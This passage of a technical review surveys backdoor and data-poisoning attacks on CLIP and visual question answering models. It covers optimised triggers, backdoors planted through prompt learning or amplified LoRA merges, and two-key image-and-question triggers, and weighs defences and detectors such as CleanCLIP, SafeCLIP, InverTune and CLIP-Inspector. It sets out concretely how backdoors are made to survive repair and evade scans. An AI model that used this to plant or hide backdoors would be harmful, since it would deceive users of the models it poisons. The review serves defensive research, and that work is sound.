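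In a more realistic test, Bansal and colleagues acted as a malicious supplier, fine-tuning OpenAI's released CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, on another 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. The attack succeeded 94.6% of the time. CleanCLIP, now using 250,000 clean pairs, reduced that to 17%, and accuracy ended at 57.0%, compared with 59.6% for the original model.

A user with labelled images can do better by fine-tuning the image encoder as an ordinary classifier. With 50,000 labelled images, this cut the success rates of all four attacks to 0.17% or less. The resulting classifier handles only one fixed set of classes, so the user loses CLIP's ability to work with any description.

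CleanCLIP's success also depends on how the developer first trained the model. Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-Training Objective*, trained models on 3 million and 6 million pairs with several losses and then applied CleanCLIP. When the original loss was stronger than CLIP's, CleanCLIP failed to remove the backdoor, even after extensive tuning. Some stronger losses already include a self-supervised task for images. A model trained with one of these learns the backdoor and the task together, so repeating the task on clean data during the repair may not change the model much.

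This is a serious limitation because developers have good reasons to prefer stronger losses, and someone who downloads a model can't choose how its developer trained it.

### Keeping the backdoor out during pretraining

A developer who controls training can try to prevent the backdoor from forming. RoCLIP, from 2023, keeps a pool of random captions and matches each picture with the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own. A patched photograph of a cat is then usually paired with a caption about something like a cat, so the false banana caption has no effect.

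RoCLIP reduces accuracy because it replaces many pictures' correct captions with approximate ones. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, who designed RoCLIP, write in *Better Safe than Sorry* (2024), their later paper on a second method called SafeCLIP, that RoCLIP can reduce performance significantly when it has to defend against larger amounts of poison.

SafeCLIP separates suspicious pairs from the rest before the model can learn from them. Speed is important, because at a poison rate of 0.01% the poisoned pairs become indistinguishable from clean ones after a single pass through the data. Training has three stages:

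1. For about five passes, each encoder trains alone, on pictures or captions only. Patched cats move towards other cats, and banana captions towards other banana captions.
2. The model trains once on all pairs with CLIP's loss, but with very small steps. This roughly aligns pictures with captions while the poisoned pairs stay far apart.
3. SafeCLIP fits two overlapping bell curves to the similarities between pictures and their captions and uses them to pick out a safe set of well-matched pairs. Only these train with CLIP's loss. The other pictures and captions continue to train separately, and the safe set grows over time.

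The order of the stages is essential. When Bansal and colleagues trained with CLIP's loss and the self-supervised tasks together on poisoned data from the start, the patch attack still succeeded 90.7% of the time.

Yang and colleagues report that SafeCLIP cut the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 0%, and that of several backdoors from as much as 100% to 0%, without loss of accuracy. They assumed an attacker who controls at most 0.15% of the data. Other groups have since measured weaker protection and a loss of accuracy. Neither method helps someone who downloads a model that is already trained.

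### A trigger that suits the target

Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) designed the attack in *BadCLIP* to survive clean fine-tuning. (Bai and colleagues gave the same name to a different attack, which works through learned prompts.) The attacker is a malicious supplier who takes OpenAI's CLIP, fine-tunes it on 500,000 pairs with 1,500 poisoned ones and republishes it. The training is standard, so an attacker who can only poison data could also use the poisoned pairs.

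An ordinary patch has no connection with bananas, so training has to create one. BadCLIP instead optimises the pattern in the patch before any poisoning, using the clean model with its weights frozen. One part of the loss moves triggered pictures towards captions about bananas. The other part concerns pictures only. For a picture $x$, its triggered version $x\oplus e$ and a real photograph $r$ of a banana, it is in essence

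$$\max\big(0,\;d(f(x\oplus e),f(r))-d(f(x\oplus e),f(x))+\eta\big),$$

where $d$ is a distance. This part reaches zero when the triggered picture is closer to the banana than to its own original by at least the margin $\eta$.

Liang, Zhu and colleagues give two reasons why the resulting backdoor should last. The first is that poisoning changes the weights less, because CLIP training pushes less on a pair that the model already matches well. If the model gives the false caption a probability of 0.01 with an ordinary patch and 0.8 with an optimised one, the push is about five times as strong with the ordinary patch (0.99 against 0.2). Smaller changes should be harder to detect and reverse.

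The second reason is that clean fine-tuning no longer conflicts with the poisoned data. Clean data contains images of real bananas with captions about bananas. If the model recognises the trigger by features it also uses for bananas, training on those pairs preserves the features the backdoor depends on.

### BadCLIP's results against CleanCLIP

The table shows success rates for zero-shot classification on ImageNet. Both repairs used 100,000 clean pairs. The third attack uses a patch from TrojVQA, an attack on models that answer questions about pictures.

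| Attack | No repair | Fine-tuning with CLIP's loss | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 96.34% | 64.52% | 17.13% |
| Faint overlay | 97.69% | 57.85% | 18.43% |
| TrojVQA patch | 98.21% | 84.50% | 44.30% |
| BadCLIP | 98.81% | 92.50% | 89.60% |

The attack lowered clean accuracy from 59.7% to 58.6%, and CleanCLIP then lowered it to 54.0%. Most of that second drop comes from CleanCLIP's fine-tuning, since it also lowered an unpoisoned model's accuracy to 55.4%.

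Clean pairs from a different collection did no better, leaving an attack success rate of 87.2%. The encoder also passed a DECREE scan, which flags an encoder if the smallest pattern it finds has a relative size below 0.1. The size was 0.136 for BadCLIP and between 0.017 and 0.054 for the other attacks in that test.

Both parts of the trigger's loss help it survive repair. After CleanCLIP, a trigger optimised only towards captions succeeded 74.5% of the time, one optimised only with pictures 65.2%, and one optimised with both 87.6%. Choosing which pictures to poison added another two percentage points.

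The proposed reasons for this persistence have weaker support. In *InverTune*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) plotted image embeddings from a clean CLIP model and found that those of pictures with and without the BadCLIP trigger overlapped, so the trigger alone hardly moved them. In poisoned models, triggered pictures formed a separate cluster, and at most 0.1% of them lay nearest to real pictures of the target. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that triggered pictures are embedded among real pictures of the target, bananas.

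The two findings may still be compatible. A linear probe on BadCLIP's encoder assigned 99.1% of triggered pictures to the target, while the other attacks scored below 0.2%. The triggered pictures can lie on the banana side of a boundary without lying close to any picture of a banana. The overlap in the clean model is also evidence that most of the effect comes from poisoning rather than from a trigger that would fool any CLIP model.

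### Newer repairs and BadCLIP++

Several groups responded with stronger fine-tuning. CleanerCLIP adds finer changes to the meaning of captions. *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) pushes both encoders away from their poisoned state to remove the trigger's effect, and uses clean data to keep them useful. When no real clean data is available, it uses synthetic images instead. Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Neural Antidote* that fine-tuning the whole model offers only marginal resistance to the newest attacks, and instead tune a prompt for each class.

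*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the attack. The trigger now looks like a small QR code, which people often see on posters and packaging. The false captions are now the original captions with a phrase about bananas inserted, so they are less obviously wrong. During training, two further terms keep the weights close to the clean model's and steer them to a flat region of the loss, where small weight changes have little effect on the backdoor.

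The attacker again fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, and clean accuracy fell from 59.7% to 58.9%.

| Defence | Ordinary patch | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ | Clean accuracy under BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.00% | 98.81% | 99.99% | 58.9% |
| CleanCLIP | 17.13% | 89.60% | 99.98% | 54.5% |
| CleanerCLIP | 38.77% | 1.61% | 96.32% | 53.2% |
| RoCLIP | 91.06% | 90.13% | 97.05% | 57.0% |
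| SafeCLIP | 0.11% | 0.12% | 0.37% | 15.2% |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate above 99.9% under nineteen defences, but this table contradicts that in three places. SafeCLIP stopped the attack almost completely. Liang, Jing and colleagues dismiss it because accuracy fell to 15–21%, even without an attack. This may be unfair, because SafeCLIP is a method for training from scratch, and a CLIP trained from scratch on 3 million pairs reaches only about 19%. If they also trained from scratch, most of the loss comes from the small dataset, not the defence.

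The ablations show how much the attack gains from control over training. With the new trigger, captions and choice of pictures, but without the two terms that act on the weights, the attack's success rate after CleanCLIP was 81.1%, lower than the original BadCLIP's 89.6%. Adding the flatness term raised it to 99.98%. Someone who can only poison the data can't add such a term, so only a malicious supplier who controls training can make the attack persist this well.

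Liang, Jing and colleagues also offer a proof that clean fine-tuning doesn't weaken the backdoor. Let $g_b$ be the gradient of the loss on triggered pictures and $g_c$ the gradient on clean ones. After one clean training step of size $\eta$, the backdoor's loss changes by at most

$$-\eta\,g_b\cdot g_c+\tfrac12\kappa\,\eta^2\|g_c\|^2,$$

where $\kappa$ measures how sharply that loss curves. They prove that under their assumptions the two gradients don't oppose each other, so $g_b\cdot g_c\ge 0$. The step is then harmless to the backdoor if

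$$\eta\le\frac{2\,g_b\cdot g_c}{\kappa\|g_c\|^2}.$$

If the gradients are at right angles, which the theorem allows, this limit is zero and the guarantee disappears. The result also covers only a single small step near the poisoned weights, while a repair takes many steps and may be designed to move far from them. The theorem explains why gentle fine-tuning can fail, but it doesn't show that other repairs will.

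### Poisoning only the captions

CleanCLIP tested only triggers in pictures. Yao and colleagues, whose targeted attack on 24 pictures appeared earlier, also planted triggers in text. Their attacker changes only the captions in the training data and doesn't know the model's architecture or training method. The poisoned data pairs pictures of boats with captions about other things, and each caption contains a trigger, either a rare nonsense word or a fixed sentence. After training, any search query that contains the trigger should return boats.

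Hit@1, the rate at which the target comes first in the search results, was 0.38% without an attack. The word trigger used 20 pictures with five captions each, or about 0.01% of the million training pairs. Clean accuracy was 33.4% without poison and between 32.0% and 34.7% with it.

| Defence | Targeted pictures misread | Word trigger, Hit@1 | Sentence trigger, Hit@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.83% | 92.66% | 98.68% |
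| CleanCLIP | 75.00% | 90.66% | 86.63% |
| RoCLIP | 70.83% | 48.21% | 91.15% |
| SafeCLIP | 64.17% | 29.72% | 60.96% |

Much of this comes from choosing captions carefully. When Yao and colleagues appended the triggers to random captions, Hit@1 was 72.1% for the word trigger and 64.4% for the sentence trigger. Their method gives priority to captions whose background details suit the target class, and uses a text generator to write more of them.

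The paper describes the attack as bypassing all three defences, which is too strong for SafeCLIP, which removed about two thirds of the word trigger's effect. But the attack still succeeded far more often than the 0% that the SafeCLIP paper reported for targeted poisoning. Even with an older way of choosing captions, it succeeded for 25% of the pictures. CleanCLIP barely affected the word trigger, perhaps because matching a caption with a reworded copy disturbs the text encoder less than matching a picture with an altered copy disturbs the image encoder.

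### Reconstructing the trigger first

InverTune, the repair by Sun, Li and colleagues, works out what the backdoor does and then changes only the neurons involved, rather than relying on general forgetting. The user needs the suspect model and 50,000 clean pictures, which can come from a different source than the training data.

InverTune first identifies the attacker's target label. It searches for a single faint pattern that makes the model misclassify as many pictures as possible, without specifying the wrong label. In a backdoored model, the easiest errors to cause are misclassifications as the attacker's target. With a BadCLIP model targeting "mushroom", the pattern increased the number of ImageNet pictures given that label from 6 to 48,623 out of 50,000. The next largest increase was about 1,000, for "agaric", a kind of mushroom.

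The signal is weaker for some other attacks. In a model with a warping trigger, the two labels rose by almost the same amount, 26.4 and 26.0 percentage points.

The second step reconstructs a trigger that leads to this label. It doesn't have to look like the original, only to activate the same behaviour, and the reconstruction for BadCLIP succeeded 89.7% of the time. The third step compares the network's activity on pictures with and without the reconstructed trigger and selects the set $C$ of neurons that respond most. It retrains only these, to minimise

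$$\sum_{i\in C}\big(a_i^{\text{clean}}-a_i^{\text{trig}}\big)^2+\beta\,\|S-S_0\|^2 .$$

Here $a_i$ is a neuron's activity, and $S_0$ and $S$ are the similarities between clean pictures and texts before and after the repair. The first term stops the neurons from responding to the trigger, and the second preserves ordinary behaviour. With $\beta=0$, the model's accuracy was only 0.12%. At the chosen value of 0.5, the attack succeeded 0.49% of the time. Doubling $\beta$ raised the attack's success rate to 5.9% and accuracy by about one percentage point.

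Sun, Li and colleagues compared the repairs on the same BadCLIP model. The other methods had 500,000 clean pairs, ten times as much data as InverTune had.

| Repair | BadCLIP success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.36% | 58.3% |
| CleanCLIP | 75.17% | 54.2% |
| CleanerCLIP | 21.16% | 51.7% |
| *Perturb and Recover* | 17.78% | 51.0% |
| InverTune | 0.49% | 55.3% |

The figure for CleanerCLIP differs from the 1.61% that Liang, Jing and colleagues measured. The choice of target doesn't explain the difference, because Sun, Li and colleagues also found 20.4% with "banana". Liang, Jing and colleagues found that CleanerCLIP worked much better against BadCLIP than against an ordinary patch, while Sun, Li and colleagues found the opposite. A single attack success rate measured after one of these repairs is therefore a poor predictor of how the repair will perform elsewhere. Results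 also vary with the network. On a CLIP vision transformer (ViT-B/32), BadCLIP still succeeded 64.6% of the time after CleanerCLIP and 76.4% after *Perturb and Recover*, but 0.17% after InverTune.

InverTune's main weakness is that it depends on its first step, the search for the backdoor's target label. When Sun, Li and colleagues deliberately gave it the wrong label, the defense still worked with "agaric", leaving an attack success rate of 0.97%, but with "bee" the rate was 78.9%. The search covers only ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and a supplier could choose a target that resembles none of them.

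### Whether any repair holds against an attacker who knows it

Defences that fine-tune with a general-purpose loss have failed against newer attacks. CleanCLIP worked against the attacks that existed when it was published but failed against the first one built to resist it. CleanerCLIP reduced BadCLIP's success rate to 1.61% in one group's tests, but BadCLIP++ later survived it 96% of the time. BadCLIP and BadCLIP++ share a first author, who also helped design CleanerCLIP and so knew the defence unusually well.

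SafeCLIP withstood BadCLIP++ but not the caption attacks, even though those attacks were not designed specifically for it. A developer could still use SafeCLIP to make poisoning harder, but how much accuracy the model would lose is uncertain.

InverTune has the best record so far, because its designers tested it against attackers who knew every detail of the defence. One attacker added a penalty to BadCLIP that made the trigger harder to reconstruct, and another optimised the trigger solely to resist reconstruction. Under the second attack, the reconstructed trigger worked only 63.5% of the time, but it was still good enough to find the right neurons. The repair reduced the success rates of both attacks to 0.13% or less, with clean accuracy at about 57.6%.

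This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the defenders designed both attacks on their own method, and designed them to obstruct the reconstruction. An attacker might do better by misleading the search for the target, for example by making the model's easiest errors lead to a harmless decoy class. The published comparisons also don't test InverTune against BadCLIP++, which includes terms for the weights meant to preserve a backdoor through small changes. InverTune changes only a few neurons but directly targets the trigger's effect, so we can't tell from the proof behind BadCLIP++ whether its backdoor would survive.

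## Backdoors planted by prompt learning on an unchanged CLIP

The attacks on CLIP described so far change the weights of its encoders. *BadCLIP: Trigger-Aware Prompt Learning for Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2024) leaves both encoders as OpenAI released them and puts the backdoor in a small network that generates part of the text prompt.

### Learning the prompt instead of writing it

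In zero-shot classification, CLIP turns each word of "a photo of a dog" into a vector before the text encoder processes the sentence. Prompt learning keeps the vector for the class name, "dog", but replaces the others with learned vectors, which need not correspond to real words. Bai and colleagues used four learned vectors of 512 numbers each and trained them on a few labelled pictures per class, while keeping both encoders frozen.

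CoOp learns one set of context vectors and uses it for every picture. Averaged over 11 datasets, it raised CLIP's accuracy from 69.3% to 82.7% on the classes it trained on, but lowered it from 74.2% to 63.2% on other classes. A later method, CoCoOp, instead trains a small two-layer network that computes context vectors for each picture from its embedding. It reached 80.5% on the training classes and 71.7% on the others.

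Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) write in *CLIP-Inspector* that organisations increasingly outsource prompt learning because they lack the data, computing power or expertise. The customer sends its pictures to a provider and gets back CLIP's original encoders with the trained network attached. The paper gives no figures for how common this is. Many customers could probably do prompt learning themselves, since it needs little data and trains few weights.

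### A prompt that reacts to the trigger

With an image-dependent prompt, the probability of class $i$ for a picture $x$ is

$$p(i\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f(x),\,g(h(x),c_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f(x),\,g(h(x),c_j))/\tau\big)},$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the image and text encoders, $h$ is the small network and $c_i$ is the vector for the class name. The picture appears on both sides of each comparison, once in its own embedding and once in the class description. A trigger can therefore change both.

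Suppose embeddings are directions on a circle. A photograph of a dog lies at 10°, the description of "dog" at 30° and the description of the target class, "cat", at 90°. If a faint trigger moves the photograph to 15° and the prompt is fixed, the model still classifies it as "dog". But if the trigger also changes the context vectors, the description of "dog" might move to 40° and that of "cat" to 20°. The photograph is then 5° from "cat" and 25° from "dog", so the model classifies it as "cat", although the photograph's own embedding has moved only 5°.

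The attacker trains the network's weights $\theta$ and the trigger $\delta$ together:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(t\mid x+\delta)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

The first term rewards classifying triggered pictures as the target class $t$, and the second rewards classifying clean pictures as their true class $y$. The constraint limits how much the trigger can change each pixel, here to at most 4 of 255 brightness levels, which is too little for people to see.

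### Results on familiar and unfamiliar classes

Bai and colleagues tested the attack on 11 datasets, including ImageNet and sets of pet, car, food, texture and satellite pictures. They trained on half of each dataset's classes, with 16 labelled pictures per class, and tested on both halves. The table shows averages over the datasets. In the last row, the attacker trains a trigger and one fixed prompt, so the trigger can change only the image embedding.

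| Prompt | Accuracy, training classes | Accuracy, other classes | Attack success, training classes | Attack success, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 69.3% | 74.2% | – | – |
| CoOp | 82.7% | 63.2% | – | – |
| CoCoOp | 80.5% | 71.7% | – | – |
| Backdoored, depends on the picture | 79.6% | 69.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Backdoored, fixed | 76.2% | 62.7% | 95.3% | 2.2% |

Replacing the image-dependent prompt with a fixed one makes little difference on the training classes, but the backdoor almost disappears on other classes. Bai and colleagues also compared clean and triggered pictures with the descriptions written for each. Average similarity to the target was highest when both the picture and the description carried the trigger's effect.

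The backdoor also carried over to other datasets. With a network trained on ImageNet, the attack succeeded at least 99.8% of the time on each of the other ten, and clean accuracy was about the same as CoCoOp's. However, only the pictures and competing labels came from other classes, while the target stayed the same. When Jindal and colleagues repeated the experiments, they added the training target to the list of unfamiliar classes. If a customer's list doesn't include the attacker's target, the model can't assign that label.

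Their replication confirms the main result, with average success rates of 99.0% on the training classes and 96.7% on the others. This agreement is reassuring because results for some of the image-only attacks vary widely between groups.

Clean accuracy usually gives the customer little warning of the backdoor. One exception was pet breeds outside the training classes, where accuracy was 84.0% with the backdoored prompt, against 97.7% with a clean CoCoOp prompt and 97.3% with a handwritten one. A customer who compared the delivered model with ordinary CLIP on new classes could notice such a drop but not identify its cause.

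The attack needs very little data. With one labelled picture per class, its success rate on three datasets was between 88% and 98%, and with four it was above 98%. On STL-10, its success rate was 98.6% with 16 pictures for each of the ten classes. BadEncoder reached 99.96% on the same dataset with 50,000 additional unlabelled pictures, but only 17.4% with 1,000.

### Why checking the encoders finds nothing

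A customer can compare the delivered encoders with OpenAI's files and find that they match, but this comparison doesn't cover the small network, which contains the backdoor. A DECREE scan would also examine only an ordinary CLIP encoder.

Methods that look for unusual image embeddings also have little to detect. Jindal and colleagues plotted the embeddings of clean and triggered pictures and found that they largely overlapped. The context vectors for triggered pictures, however, collapsed into a single cluster. Neural Cleanse tests the whole classifier, but it searches for a small patch, and this trigger slightly changes the whole picture.

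General repair methods also did poorly. On a dataset of everyday objects, the attack still succeeded 87% to 89% of the time after CleanCLIP and about 99% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. Discarding the provider's network and writing the prompts by hand should work much better, since Xiang and colleagues found that the attack needs both the poisoned prompt and the trigger. But the customer would then lose about ten percentage points of accuracy on the training classes, which is the improvement they had paid for.

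### Reconstructing the trigger from unrelated pictures

Jindal and colleagues designed CLIP-Inspector to test the delivered classifier as a whole. The auditor needs the classifier's weights, a list of possible target classes and about 1,000 unlabelled pictures. These pictures can be unrelated to the customer's task because the backdoor also works on unrelated pictures.

For each class $c$, the method searches for a faint pattern that pushes all the pictures into that class. If $s_k(x)$ is the similarity between picture $x$ and the description of class $k$, and $D$ is the set of pictures, it solves

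$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[s_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq c}s_k(x+\delta)\Big].$$

The term in brackets is class $c$'s lead over its strongest competitor. The search makes only one pass through the pictures, so finding a pattern that works well suggests that the model contains a shortcut to that class. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, the reconstructed pattern moved 94.7% of pictures to the target class in a model with Bai and colleagues' backdoor, but 7.5% in a clean model.

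CLIP-Inspector then scores each class by its pattern's success rate and by how low the loss was during the search, both measured in standard deviations from the average over all classes. It flags the model if any class's score is at least two standard deviations above the average score.

The main test used 50 models, one clean and four backdoored for each of ten datasets. One backdoor was Bai and colleagues' own, and the other three were older kinds adapted to prompt learning: an overlay, a warp and a sparse, faint pattern. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 models correctly, missing two of the 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagging one of the ten clean ones. It identified the right target class in 37 cases. Its AUC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for an adapted Neural Cleanse.

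The method detected 95% of the backdoored models, and its overall accuracy was 94%. The paper's conclusion mistakenly reports the 94% as the detection rate. Flagging every model would have been 80% accurate, since four fifths of them were backdoored. The false-alarm rate is much less certain than the detection rate, because the method wrongly flagged one of the ten clean models, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to above 40%.

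The threshold also looks low. If the scores of 50 classes in a clean model followed a bell curve, the highest would be more than two standard deviations above the mean about two-thirds of the time. The supplement mentions another condition, that a reconstructed trigger must work on at least half of the pictures, which may keep most clean models from being flagged.

All three errors came from datasets of aircraft models, textures and satellite pictures, on which CLIP itself performs poorly. When a model can't separate its classes well, the attacker's target stands out less. The tests also limited the search to at most 50 candidate classes, always including the true target, which made it easier. Scanning 50 classes took just under an hour on one A100 graphics processor, so 1,000 classes would take most of a day. A customer who can only send queries to the provider's model can't use the method.

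### An attacker who expects the inspection

Jindal and colleagues also trained a backdoor to resist their method. After the usual training, they added random noise to the trigger and trained the model to classify pictures with these noisy triggers correctly, so that only the exact trigger would work. This reduced the attack's success rate from 99% to 64% on the training classes and from 97% to 48% on other classes.

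They report that CLIP-Inspector still detected eight of the ten models, but the correct count may be seven. They excluded the model for human actions because its reconstructed trigger worked on fewer than half of the pictures. The trigger for the textures model worked on only 32%, so that model should fail the same condition.

If the auditor also has labelled pictures from the customer's task, they can use the reconstructed trigger to repair the model. Fine-tuning the network on correctly labelled pictures with this trigger added cut the success rate of Bai and colleagues' attack from 98.5% to 7.6% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

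An outside test in November 2026 suggests that CLIP-Inspector also works on backdoors that weren't planted by prompt learning. Jin and colleagues built a backdoor that stays inactive in an encoder until the customer fine-tunes the model. They adapted CLIP-Inspector and ran it on five CLIP models with this backdoor. It flagged all five, and its repair reduced the attack's success rate to 2.15%, with a clean accuracy of 95.1%. None of the six other defences they tested reliably removed the backdoor without a large loss of accuracy.

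Jindal and colleagues did not test triggers that are part of the scene. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) had already described such an attack, though Jindal and colleagues believed that nobody had demonstrated one on CLIP. The attack poisons the training data with unedited photographs that contain a chosen concept, relabelled as the target class. A search for faint noise might not find this kind of trigger.

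### Shared prompts, low-rank updates and merged models

Federated learning can also spread a backdoor when the participants train a shared prompt instead of an encoder. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *BadPromptFL*, showed that a few malicious participants can pass a backdoor to all the others when the server averages everyone's prompts. The attack had success rates above 90% and again left CLIP's encoders unchanged.

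Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) also adapts CLIP by training few parameters, but it changes what the encoder computes. It adds the product of two thin matrices, $BA$, to a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only $B$ and $A$. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 16,384 numbers instead of about a million. People often share these adapted models, and others merge several of them by combining their weight changes.

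Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoBAM*, studied a merge of six CLIP image encoders, one of them malicious. An earlier attack, BadMerging, worked well when the attacker retrained all the weights but much less well with LoRA, probably because the changes were too small. Yin and colleagues therefore trained a malicious and a harmless LoRA version and amplified the difference between them:

$$\theta_{\text{upload}}=\theta_{\text{harmless}}+\lambda\,(\theta_{\text{malicious}}-\theta_{\text{harmless}}),\qquad \lambda>1 .$$

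A plain average of six models would keep only a sixth of the attacker's change, so amplifying the change several times roughly offsets the averaging. The difference contains mainly what the backdoor requires to work, whereas amplifying all the malicious model's weights destroyed the attack. The table shows success rates for one of the merging methods.

| Attack | On the attacker's own task | On another contributor's task |
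|---|---|---|
| BadMerging, all weights retrained | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| BadMerging with LoRA | 57.3% | 35.3% |
| *LoBAM* | 99.4% | 99.0% |

*LoBAM* did about as well with two other merging methods. Its success rate was between 71% and 90% with a fourth, which learns a separate weight for each contribution.

Yin and colleagues argue that the amplified model is hard to spot because it lies about as far from the original CLIP as benign models do. But the benign models in that comparison had all their weights retrained. The unamplified malicious LoRA models were only about a tenth as far from the original, and benign LoRA models are presumably about as close. If every contributor used LoRA, a simple check on the size of each change might expose the attacker. Yin and colleagues tested whether the attack works in that setting, but not whether it stays hidden.

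Some users also subtract a downloaded weight change to remove an ability from a model. *BADTV* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines two backdoors in one full-size change, so that one works when the user adds the change and the other when the user subtracts it. It reports near-perfect success rates on CLIP models. Comparing weights with the official release doesn't help against either of these merging attacks, because a model fine-tuned without a backdoor also differs from the original.

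## Triggers that need both an image and a question

In the attacks described so far, a single trigger in a picture or a text was enough. A model that answers questions about pictures takes both a picture and a question as input, so an attacker can split the trigger between them. Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) built the first backdoors of this kind in *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*. One of their models answered "wallet" to almost any question about any picture if the picture had a small patch in the middle and the question began with "consider". With only the patch or only the word, it nearly always answered normally.

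Requiring both triggers makes users less likely to discover the backdoor by accident. Suppose one question in 1,000 begins with the trigger word, and one picture in 10,000 contains something that works like the patch. If the two are unrelated, ordinary users would combine them about once in 10 million questions.

### How models answered questions about pictures in 2021

Most systems at the time used two networks. The first was an object detector, which finds and names the objects in a picture. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (2017) describes how the detector draws a box around each region that looks like an object and produces a list of numbers for each one, called the region's features.

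The second network combined these features with the question. In the design that *Pythia v0.1* (2018) summarises, it turns the question into a vector $q$ and uses this to give each region's features $v_i$ a weight $\alpha_i$. For "What colour is the dog?", the region with the dog should get the most weight. The network adds up the weighted features, multiplies the result by the question vector element by element, and scores a fixed list of possible answers:

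$$\hat v=\sum_i \alpha_i(q)\,v_i,\qquad \text{scores}=\sigma\big(W\,(g(\hat v)\odot h(q))\big).$$

Here $g$ and $h$ are small learned layers that give the two vectors the same length, $W$ is a matrix of learned weights and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function.

Developers kept the detector frozen, and many never ran it because they could download features that others had extracted. Walmer and colleagues therefore assume that the user gets the detector from a trusted source and only the second network from a malicious supplier, so the supplier can't train the detector to recognise the patch.

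### Making the detector notice the patch

The detector passes on only its 36 highest-scoring regions, and it was trained to find ordinary objects, not coloured squares. Sometimes none of these regions covers the patch, and when one does, the detector's label for it varies. It sometimes labelled a blue square as a blue sign and a magenta one as a lit screen.

A simplified case shows why this harms the attack. Suppose the detector registers the patch in 80% of pictures. In the other 20%, the second network can't distinguish an example with both keys from one with only the trigger word, although the two have different answers in training. If the training data contains equal numbers of both, then for every 100 word-only examples with the correct answer, 20 examples that look the same to the network have the attacker's answer. The attack will probably fail on many of the pictures where the detector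 misses the patch. The network may also give the attacker's answer to the word alone when its confidence in the correct answer is low.

Both problems appeared in the experiments. The best of five plain coloured patches succeeded 80.1% of the time on average, and the trigger word alone set off the backdoor on almost 30% of questions.

Walmer and colleagues solved this by changing the patch until the frozen detector took it for a chosen object. For a patch $p$ meant to look like purple flowers, they minimised

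$$\sum_i\Big[-\log P_i(\text{flowers})-\lambda\log P_i(\text{purple})\Big],$$

where $P_i$ is the probability that the detector gives a label for region $i$ of a picture containing the patch, and $\lambda$ is a weight. They chose combinations of object and attribute that the detector knew but rarely found in ordinary pictures. The resulting patch doesn't have to look like flowers to a person.

With this patch, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time, while the trigger word alone worked on only 1.1% of questions. Four patches with other target objects succeeded at least 89% of the time. Pasting in a real picture of the object worked poorly, often worse than a plain colour. Optimising a patch took from under an hour to about six hours on one graphics processor, depending on the detector.

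### Teaching the model "and"

Walmer and colleagues divided the poisoned examples into three equal groups. The first group has both keys and the attacker's answer. The second has only the patch, the third has only the word, and both keep the correct answer. To test whether the one-key examples matter, they also trained models without them. The last two columns below show how often the models gave the attacker's answer, using the purple-flowers patch.

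| Patch | Trigger word | Answer in training | With one-key examples | Without one-key examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Correct | – | – |
| Yes | No | Correct | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| No | Yes | Correct | 1.1% | 98.2% |
| Yes | Yes | Attacker's | 98.3% | 99.99% |

Without the one-key examples in the two middle rows, the training data fits three rules equally well: respond to the patch, respond to the word, or respond only to both. The one-key examples rule out the first two. Models trained without them learned an ordinary text backdoor and ignored the patch. The word is the easiest to learn because it is always the same token, while the patch reaches the second network only through the detector.

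Attention maps suggest how the combined rule works. Models with an optimised patch focused on the patch when the question contained the trigger word. Without the word, they focused on the objects needed to answer the question, even though the patch was still in the image.

### Poison rates and the TrojVQA collection

These results used a poison rate of 1%, counting all three groups together, so only about a third of 1% of the training examples had the attacker's answer. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the optimised patch and the word together triggered the backdoor 91.1% of the time, and the word alone did so 1.3% of the time. The best plain patch did much worse, with 66.7% for both keys and 45.1% for the word alone. Even a poison rate of 10% lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

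Walmer and colleagues then varied the triggers, target answers and networks, combining four detectors with ten question-answering networks of 23 million to 210 million parameters. Two-key attacks succeeded 91.8% of the time on average with optimised patches and 77.2% with plain ones. More accurate networks tended to be better at learning to require both keys. With the smallest detector, for example, the trigger word alone worked 12.2% of the time on the smallest network and 7.2% on the largest, while the two keys together worked about 88% of the time on both. But attacks worked less well on the most advanced detector than on the second most advanced.

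TrojVQA is a public collection of 840 models for testing defences. It has 240 clean models, 240 with two-key backdoors and 360 with one-key backdoors. A first attempt to detect the backdoors by looking for unusual weights in the last layer did little better than chance.

### Reconstructing both triggers at once

Scanners such as Neural Cleanse look for a trigger in only one kind of input. If a scanner changes only the images, even the attacker's exact patch will seem harmless, because training examples with only the patch or only the trigger words taught the model to ignore either one by itself. A search for trigger words fails for the same reason.

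Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023), in *TIJO*, search for both triggers together. Several of them had also worked on the attack. Their method needs the suspect model and a few clean examples. For each possible answer $y$, it looks for a word $w$ and a vector $u$ that minimise

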